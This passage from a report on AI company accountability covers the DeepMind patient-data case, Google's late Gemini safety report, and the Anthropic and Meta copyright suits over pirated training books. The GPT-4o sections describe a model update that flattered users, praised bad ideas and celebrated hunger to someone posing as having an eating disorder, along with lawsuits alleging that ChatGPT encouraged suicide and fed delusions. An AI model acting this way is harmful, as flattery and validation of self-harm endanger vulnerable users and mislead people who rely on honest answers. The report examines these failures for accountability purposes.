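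Prismall's claim failed because of that condition. The action couldn't examine the individual circumstances of 1.6 million people, so he could seek only the damages due to the least affected member. The High Court considered a hypothetical member who had visited hospital once, for nothing sensitive, whose record didn't mention the medical condition and who was not upset by the transfer. In May 2023, it ruled that such a person had no realistic prospect of winning and struck out the claim.

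The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains. The judges accepted that patients can normally expect identifiable medical notes to stay private. But a claim must also be serious enough, and a patient who had described the visit on social media might no longer have that expectation. If some members of the group had no claim, its members did not all share the same interest. The courts never held a trial on whether Google and DeepMind had misused anyone's records.

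Google and DeepMind therefore paid neither a fine nor damages. In the delay calculation, L was little more than legal costs and damage to their reputation. A small harm to each of 1.6 million people may be large in total, but English law gave those people no practical way to combine their claims.

### A review panel without the power to stop

When DeepMind launched its health division in February 2016, two months before the *New Scientist* investigation, it appointed nine outside reviewers who were free to criticise it in public. They met quarterly and published a report each year. Suleyman and King (2017) said in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the panel had full access to the company's work.

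In its first report, in July 2017, the panel found no sign that DeepMind shared patient data with Google, but warned that public suspicion could hold back useful work, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017). In its second, the panel asked DeepMind to explain how its health business would make money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018). The question was reasonable because DeepMind had taken on hospital work with no clear source of income.

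In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its health team would move to Google, which ended the panel. The reviewers could embarrass DeepMind, but they had no say in the reorganisation. DeepMind said the panel suited a British unit and not a global one, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. Techzine, summarising the Wall Street Journal, also describes earlier disputes over the panel's access to information, how far its recommendations were binding and how independent DeepMind was from Google. DOTmed reported that Powles called the move a breach of trust because DeepMind had promised never to connect Streams with Google.

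DeepMind's founders wanted stronger protection for the whole laboratory and spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, including a legal structure like a non-profit's. They argued that a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May. DeepMind therefore has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust, and its parent company makes the final decisions on policy. Google used that authority in February 2025, when it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

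### Researchers move towards products

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made DeepMind much more important to Google's business. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to speed up work on the models that became Gemini. In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app joined DeepMind, so one organisation now did the research, built the model and ran the chatbot. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun holding back some research papers that might help competitors.

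Meta went through a similar change. Its research laboratory, FAIR, was founded in 2013 and had considerable freedom to publish. In 2023 Meta set up a separate group to put generative AI into its products, and in 2025 it brought its AI teams together as Meta Superintelligence Labs. That October it cut about 600 jobs from the new organisation, some of them at FAIR.

These changes don't prove that either company tested its models less. Researchers who work next to a product team may find faults sooner and have a better chance of getting them fixed. But they also share the team's deadlines, and a lab that publishes less gives outsiders less to check.

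### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. It did not publish the safety report, or model card, at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported the missing card on 9 April and noted that Google had made promises about such reports at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had labelled the March version experimental, but the public could already use it.

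At the 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to assess the risks of frontier models, set limits on acceptable risk and be open about how they do it. The campaign group PauseAI argued that Google had broken the first and eighth commitments. The first is to assess risks before release, with outside evaluations where appropriate. The eighth is to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment.

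Google's first card did not mention outside testing. Google updated it on 28 April to mention external testers, but did not name them or say whether any government was involved, according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*. PauseAI said the late card broke only the spirit of the first commitment, which seems right, because the commitments set no deadline for publishing a report. Its complaint under the eighth commitment is stronger, because Google did not answer a simple question about government testing, even when reporters asked.

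In August 2025, 60 British legislators signed an open letter that PauseAI organised. They called the delay in Google DeepMind's safety report "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), and asked Google to commit to a timetable for future safety reports. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned that treating such promises as optional could lead to a dangerous race.

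Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told TIME that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It also named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google gave the institute the model only after the March release, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. Testing after release can still lead to better safeguards, but it can't delay the launch.

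The legislators had no power to demand the report or penalise Google for its lateness. Google's practice improved with its next major model, Gemini 3. When it launched the model in November 2025, it published a model card and a report under its safety framework, and said it had given the UK institute early access. That summer it had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits companies to send safety reports on their most powerful models to an EU regulator. Under the British arrangement, Google still decided when the institute saw a model and how much to publish about the results.

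## Training on pirated books: Anthropic, Meta and copyright law

Training a language model takes an enormous amount of text, and much of the best text is copyrighted. Between 2021 and 2024, Anthropic and Meta both downloaded books from shadow libraries, websites that offer copyrighted works for free without permission. Authors sued both companies. In June 2025, two judges of the same California court ruled, two days apart, that the training in each case was lawful, though they disagreed about much else. Despite the ruling in its case, Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

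### Why the labs wanted books

Web pages are plentiful, and about two-thirds of the training data for Meta's first two Llama models came from a free archive of them, according to Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Books are better training material, he writes, because they are long, consistent and well written, which helps a model keep track of long passages. In an internal message that the plaintiffs filed as evidence, a Meta employee wrote that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP".

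Meta first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, a small sum beside the $460 billion or more that Meta expected generative AI to earn over ten years. Finding someone to pay was harder, because individual authors usually held the rights and no organisation could license them collectively. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price.

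In October 2022, Meta downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), a large shadow library of pirated books, to find out whether the books would improve Llama. It planned to license them if they did. But in spring 2023, after staff escalated the question to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. It then found that LibGen held most of the works the publishers could license and abandoned the licensing talks.

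Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, describes how Anthropic acquired pirated books. In January or February 2021, around the time the company was founded, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. Anthropic took at least five million copies from LibGen that June and two million from another shadow library in July 2022. Alsup concluded that Anthropic could have bought books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". The phrase comes from an exhibit filed by the authors suing Anthropic.

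By 2024 Anthropic had become less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", according to another of the authors' exhibits. It hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars buying millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic also kept the pirated files.

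### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: lawful training, unlawful library

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic relied on fair use, a rule of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. Copying is easier to defend if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

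Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for one purpose, to train its models. Alsup divided the copying into three uses and ruled on each.

| What Anthropic did | Fair use? | Alsup's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copied books to train models | Yes | The models produce new text, and the authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their books |
| Scanned printed books it had bought | Yes | One digital copy replaced one paper copy and stayed inside the company |
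| Kept pirated books in a permanent library | No | The files replaced copies it could have bought, and it kept them even after deciding not to train on them |

Alsup compared training to a person who reads widely and then writes something new. He left authors free to sue over a model that reproduces their work. He doubted that a company could ever justify taking a book from a pirate site when it could have bought a copy, although he did not need that rule to decide the case. Fortune (2025) reported that buying the same book later would not cancel the company's liability but might reduce the damages.

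### From six books to 482,000

US copyright law lets a court award damages without proof of financial loss. The normal range is $750 to $30,000 for each work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Alsup's order lists six pirated books by the three authors, so Anthropic risked at most $900,000 on those books.

That changed when Alsup let the three authors represent other owners of the pirated books in a class action. For the roughly 482,000 works that eventually qualified, the legal minimum in damages is about $360 million and the maximum about $72 billion. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports potential damages in the hundreds of billions, but a total that high would have required well over a million works at the highest rate. Even the lower figures seriously threatened a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue.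 The patients in the DeepMind case had no fixed minimum award.

Anthropic settled in August 2025, before a damages trial scheduled for that December. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,100 a work before costs. That is roughly four times the legal minimum and 2% of the maximum. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. She rejected complaints that the sum was too small because a trial would also have carried risks for the authors.

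National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) sets out the terms of the settlement. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two large shadow libraries and any copies made from them, except material it must legally preserve. It told the court that it had not used those datasets to train any model it released commercially. The settlement covers only past copying of the listed works, so owners can still sue over Claude's output, later conduct or books missing from the list. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Another 350 owners, with 1,802 works, had opted out, and some are suing separately.

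The first settlement payments went out in the week of 23 November 2026. They cover about 70% of each award, and the rest will follow once Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The novelist Courtney Milan, one of the first to be paid, expected about $2,200 per work in the first payment and the rest early in 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026).

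Many authors will receive much less than the full payment for a book because they share it with publishers. They usually split it evenly, but textbook authors get only 10% to 15%, or roughly $300 to $450 a book. NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout* describes publishers claiming a share of the payments for books whose rights had gone back to the author. Two law firms are appealing their exclusion from the $101.6 million in legal fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

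### *Kadrey v. Meta*: a win on weak evidence

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta in 2023. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training is transformative, but he gave more weight to whether the copying harms the market for the originals. He rejected the authors' two main arguments about harm. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks. They also argued that Meta had cost them licence fees for AI training, and Chhabria held that copyright did not entitle them to that market.

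Chhabria thought the authors could have won with a different argument. A model trained on romance novels can produce an endless supply of new ones, which may take sales from human writers even if no new novel copies a protected sentence. Lawyers call this market dilution. Chhabria expected it to make unlicensed training illegal in most cases, but these authors barely raised it and offered no evidence that Llama would reduce their sales. He therefore ruled for Meta, and stressed that the decision affected only the thirteen authors.

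Alsup had dismissed the same concern by comparing training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria called the analogy inapt because one person with a model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time it would otherwise take. He seems right about the economics, but a future claimant would still have to show that the model caused sales to fall.

The judges also differed on piracy. Chhabria held that downloading from a shadow library was relevant to fair use but did not automatically rule it out. Anthropic might therefore have done better before him on the downloads, though worse on the training.

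### How unsettled the law was

The labs argue that training turns books into something new, and that no court had ruled against it when they collected the data. Both judges accepted the first argument. The second is also reasonable when limited to training, since judges still disagreed about it in 2025. That year, a Delaware judge rejected fair use for a legal search tool trained to compete with the service it copied from, though that tool did not generate text.

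The law on downloading from pirate sites was more settled. Alsup could cite rulings from 2001 and 2005 against music file-sharing, and Anthropic accepted for the purposes of its motion that it had acted in bad faith. It argued that it could have obtained the books without paying the authors, by borrowing them from a library or buying them second-hand. That is a reasonable point about how much the authors lost, but Alsup replied that Anthropic had done neither when it took the pirated copies.

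The settlement means that no appeal court will test Alsup's ruling that training is fair use, so the ruling creates no binding precedent, as Thubron points out in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*. An Anthropic lawyer therefore overstated the ruling's force by describing it as "the law today" after the settlement's final approval.

### Cases still open in late 2026

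In June 2026, the authors suing Meta asked for permission to appeal the fair use ruling immediately because judges had reached different answers (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). Meta opposed the request and said the question was not novel enough (Weld, 2026, *Meta Fights Authors' Bid For Quick Appeal In AI Training Case*).

The case over how Meta obtained the books continues. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people usually upload parts of a file to others while downloading it. The authors suing Meta say it left uploading switched on because blocking it would have slowed the downloads. TorrentFreak's *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues* reports Meta's response that any uploading was an inherent part of a download made for a lawful purpose. Rightsholders sought records from OpenAI and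 Anthropic to challenge this defence, but a magistrate judge refused, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

The most important pending case may be the one that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Other news publishers have since joined, and together they claim rights in 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial. The judge had not yet done so as of 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

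The newspapers have much more evidence of market harm than the authors had against Meta. In their filings, they quote Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, describing OpenAI's products as "largely substitutive" and an existential threat to publishers. They also cite Microsoft data in which users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the *Times* and the *Daily News* 83% to 93% less often than users of ordinary Bing search.

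The newspapers chose these passages, and Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* reports that lawyers disagree about how much they prove. Copilot can look up articles while answering a question, so the fall in clicks does not show how much harm training on them caused. In September 2026 the US Justice Department backed OpenAI, arguing that the public benefits of training far outweigh any competitive harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*.

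CNA's *New York Times-led group asks court to sanction OpenAI* reports that the newspapers also asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI lied about whether it could search its systems for their articles, and that it deleted billions of relevant chats or made them unsearchable. Anthropic faces a separate $3 billion claim from music publishers over more than 20,000 songs and other works.

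### A penalty or a price

The settlement looks very different depending on which year's revenue it is compared with.

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $1.5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025, when it settled | nearly $4.6bn | about 33% |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | about $35bn | about 4% |
| Run rate at the end of October 2026 | $81bn | about 2% |

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's revenue run rate rose sevenfold in the year to July 2026, to $65 billion. That would mean a run rate of about $9 billion in July 2025, shortly before the settlement, and the settlement would be 16% of that. But that run rate is hard to reconcile with revenue of less than $4.6 billion for all of 2025.

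The settlement equaled a third of a year's revenue, a heavy cost for a company already making large losses. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much every eight days. It had also raised $65 billion from investors in May, before the court gave final approval. Because it had grown so fast, Anthropic could afford the settlement by the time the authors were paid, and it did not have to withdraw a model.

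This supports the view that the law put a price on the downloading only after it had happened. The threat of damages did not stop Anthropic in 2021, when it had no product to sell and little for a court to take, so L in the delay calculation was small. Meta was not stopped by an actual lawsuit. It downloaded another huge collection, Anna's Archive, in early 2024, after the authors had sued.

But Anthropic paid a high price for what it got. Spread over all seven million pirated copies, including duplicates, the settlement comes to more than $200 a copy, far more than a second-hand book usually costs. If Anthropic's statement about its commercial models is accurate, the pirated files also contributed little directly to its sales. Anthropic had started buying books months before anyone sued, partly because of legal worries, which suggests that the law had some deterrent effect.

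The deterrent works mainly against piracy. A lab that can buy a used book for a few dollars has little reason to risk $3,000 by downloading it. But the author earns nothing from a second-hand sale, and under Alsup's ruling the lab can scan the book and train on it without the author's permission. Labs will have a stronger reason to negotiate with authors if other courts accept Chhabria's argument about market dilution.

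## GPT-4o: short testing, a flattering update and the lawsuits that followed

The lawsuits over GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model from May 2024 to August 2025, mostly concern deaths and mental illness. Families say that OpenAI rushed the model to market and designed it to keep people talking. OpenAI has admitted that it compressed the safety testing before the launch and later released an update despite doubts among some of its own testers. It is much harder to establish whether either decision led to anyone's death.

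### A launch date set before the tests

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The model could hold a spoken conversation and respond to images, and OpenAI offered it to free users as well as subscribers. One of the families suing OpenAI alleges that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google. The timing is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it.

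GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had chosen, according to a July 2024 Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. Three unnamed people said members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

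A member of OpenAI's preparedness team admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it", but said a week was enough to complete the tests. His team had rehearsed them beforehand and had agreed with senior managers that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work.

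The fallback was a sensible precaution. It kept m small in the delay calculation, because a bad result would have meant some loss of quality but no delay to the launch. Even the employees who complained expected the model to pass. But the tests covered catastrophic abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and another month of them would probably have revealed little about how GPT-4o responds to a suicidal teenager over hundreds of conversations. In its system card, published in August 2024, nearly three months after the launch, OpenAI discussed users' emotional reliance on the model as a subject for further study.

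### Testing times from GPT-4 to o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The main figures on record for testing time measure different things.

| Model | Release | Reported testing time | Whose time it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | A person who tested the model, speaking to the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's preparedness team, after rehearsals |
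| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week | Some testers, according to the Financial Times |
| o3 | April 2025 | Three weeks | The evaluation group METR, by its own account |

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, which is plausible, so shorter testing isn't always worse. But the GPT-4 tester also told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had been discovered only two months into the work. METR warned that it had only brief, limited access to o3, and that more effort might have drawn out stronger performance.

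Other AI labs were in a hurry too. In a February 2025 memo, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told AI employees to stop "building nanny products". That May, CNBC spoke to more than a dozen AI professionals in Silicon Valley, who described ever tighter schedules for staff. Some of them had left their companies and another sells safety audits, so they may not be typical, but their accounts agree with what OpenAI's own staff said about GPT-4o.

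### How the April 2025 update learned to flatter

OpenAI regularly retrains the model behind ChatGPT to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt. Reward signals score the replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The result depends on how much weight each signal has.

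The April 2025 update combined several changes, including fresher data, new ways to use ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked good by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check.

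An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training uses only the main signal, the honest reply scores higher. If the main signal gets 60% of the weight and user approval gets 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

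Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. It then ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of people using the old one, and the new version also did well. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though others were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

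The test metrics conflicted with the testers' impressions, and OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote a week later. The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the model to please people.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the trial had also been more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI's account lists usage patterns among the things an A/B test measures, but doesn't describe a commercial motive. The company trusted a measure of quality that was also a measure of commercial success. This explains the decision better than a simple trade of safety for revenue, because postponing a routine update would have cost little in sales.

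OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas. When one person pretended to have an eating disorder, the model replied with slogans celebrating hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

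OpenAI then changed its release rules so that behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testers, try some models first with volunteers and announce even small updates. The changes are useful, and the public explanation was unusually frank, but only OpenAI enforces the new rules.

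### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. He died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed instructions, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations.

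OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company attributes the harm to his "misuse" of the product and points out that its terms forbid users to seek advice on self-harm. The company also says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people around him had ignored his pleas for help, and that a medicine had made his depression worse. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The full chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't judge which side quotes them more fairly.

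Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response disturbing and said Raine had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to work. OpenAI's terms-of-service argument seems weak when the user is a child in distress. Its argument about his earlier illness is stronger. However, on the day the family sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and Raine's parents say he had many of them.

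Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update, so that update can't have contributed to his death. His parents' case is about the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored when it rolled back the update.

### Defect, warning, negligence and cause

The families rely on long-established rules about dangerous products, including strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defectively designed because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). California courts can also find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible.

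A failure-to-warn claim requires a risk that the company knew or could have known about and did not adequately disclose. In a negligence claim, a court asks whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and the one-week test and the testers' doubts would be relevant.

For a product liability claim to succeed, a court must first accept that a chatbot is a product. Raine appears to be the first case to test this for a general-purpose chatbot, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The defendants later settled with the family that sued, so the case never reached a verdict. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California.

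Claimants must then prove causation, which in California means showing that the product was a substantial factor in the harm, though not necessarily the only one. People who discuss suicide with a chatbot are often ill already, and nobody can observe what they would have done without it. At the world's suicide rate of about nine per 100,000 people a year, a group of 800 million, roughly ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025, would have about 70,000 suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Deaths among users therefore don't by themselves show that ChatGPT is dangerous.

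Chat logs are better evidence because they record what ChatGPT wrote to a user and when. The family of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, quotes a warm farewell that ChatGPT sent after he indicated, at about four in the morning, that it was time to end his life. A jury could reasonably conclude that such a message at that moment made a difference, but proving that he would otherwise have lived is still difficult.

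### How many users are in distress

OpenAI published its own estimates in October 2025. The last column applies them to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
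| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

OpenAI produced these figures by defining worrying conversations in detail, with help from mental health clinicians, and then using automated tools to estimate how often they occurred. It cautioned that such conversations are rare, so small differences in method can greatly change the totals. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would add 800,000 people to the weekly total. Automated detection would also miss anyone who hid their distress.

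The figures show how many people were in trouble while using ChatGPT, but not how many of them it made worse or persuaded to seek help. They still make it hard for OpenAI to argue that suicidal users are unforeseeable.

### Twelve cases before one judge

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate twelve cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Despite the article's title, some of the claimants are alive and are suing over delusions or other psychological harm. Of eight cases described in the request for coordination, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

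One of the coordinated cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, the ChatGPT user Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Lawyers for the two estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss his estate's suit as an improper duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Seeborg refused in April 2026 because whether the chatbot led to her killing is a different question from whether it led to his suicide, though he decided neither question.

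Survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and victims' families have also sued OpenAI. The company denies responsibility and in November 2026 asked a federal court to dismiss their amended claims, arguing that established law doesn't recognise them, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

The newer suits extend beyond GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI had removed that model from ChatGPT. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that the chatbot drew him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism, and that nobody alerted them when, 23 days before his death, he asked it about ending his life. They want OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe.

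No court appears to have ruled by early December 2026 on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

### Nine states sue

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that the company put speed and profit before safety, ignored internal warnings and made ChatGPT flatter users to make them use it more. He also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to International Business Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman, Accusing Company of Prioritizing Profits*. OpenAI responded to similar earlier claims by saying that ChatGPT is no substitute for mental health care and that the company keeps improving how the model responds to people in crisis.

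In September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). This would go much further than damages because it would limit what OpenAI could develop.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text. They mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of moving from one release to the next with too little testing.

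These suits may avoid part of the causation problem. A state suing over deceptive marketing mainly has to show that the company misled consumers, which is easier than showing why a particular person died. The states can quote OpenAI's public promises, such as the claim on its parental controls page that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind". But that phrase is vague, and a court may want a more specific false claim. As of early December, none of the nine states appears to have won a ruling on the substance of its case.

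### The federal inquiry and California's SB 243

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, limit young people's use and make money from user engagement. The FTC can compel these answers as part of an industry study without accusing anyone of breaking the law, but it would need a separate case to penalise a company or make it change a product.

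California went further the following month, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill known as SB 243. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt. The main duties are:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
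- maintain and publish a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from those minors;
- report the number of crisis referrals to the state each year, from July 2027.

A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Like the minimum awards in copyright law, this gives people with modest losses a reason to sue. SB 243 doesn't require companies to test chatbots before release or get official approval for them. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill might amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots.

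### Safer settings and users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. They work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours, switch off features and receive an alert if the system and a human reviewer detect signs of acute distress. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as when they are active and how long they have had an account. It applies stricter settings to anyone it thinks may be under 18, and adults can prove their age if the estimate is wrong.

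The company also retrained its newer model, GPT-5, with advice from clinicians. In October 2025 it reported that the model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI designed and ran that test itself, and the clinicians who reviewed its models' replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Many customers disliked the more cautious ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o. Users protested that the replacement was cold, and some described losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, which gave people attached to the old model a reason to keep paying. The Raines sued OpenAI that same month.

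The New York Times reported that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that users weren't connecting with the safer version. He set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that OpenAI would relax some of the limits it had added for mental health reasons, because they had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for people without mental health problems. Those users had a fair complaint, and better age checks could let a company treat adults and children differently. But relaxing the limits could also bring in more daily users.

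OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite another round of protests and petitions. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That may have been several hundred thousand people, but by then OpenAI could withdraw the model at very little commercial cost.

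## Grok: sexualised images and the regulators' response

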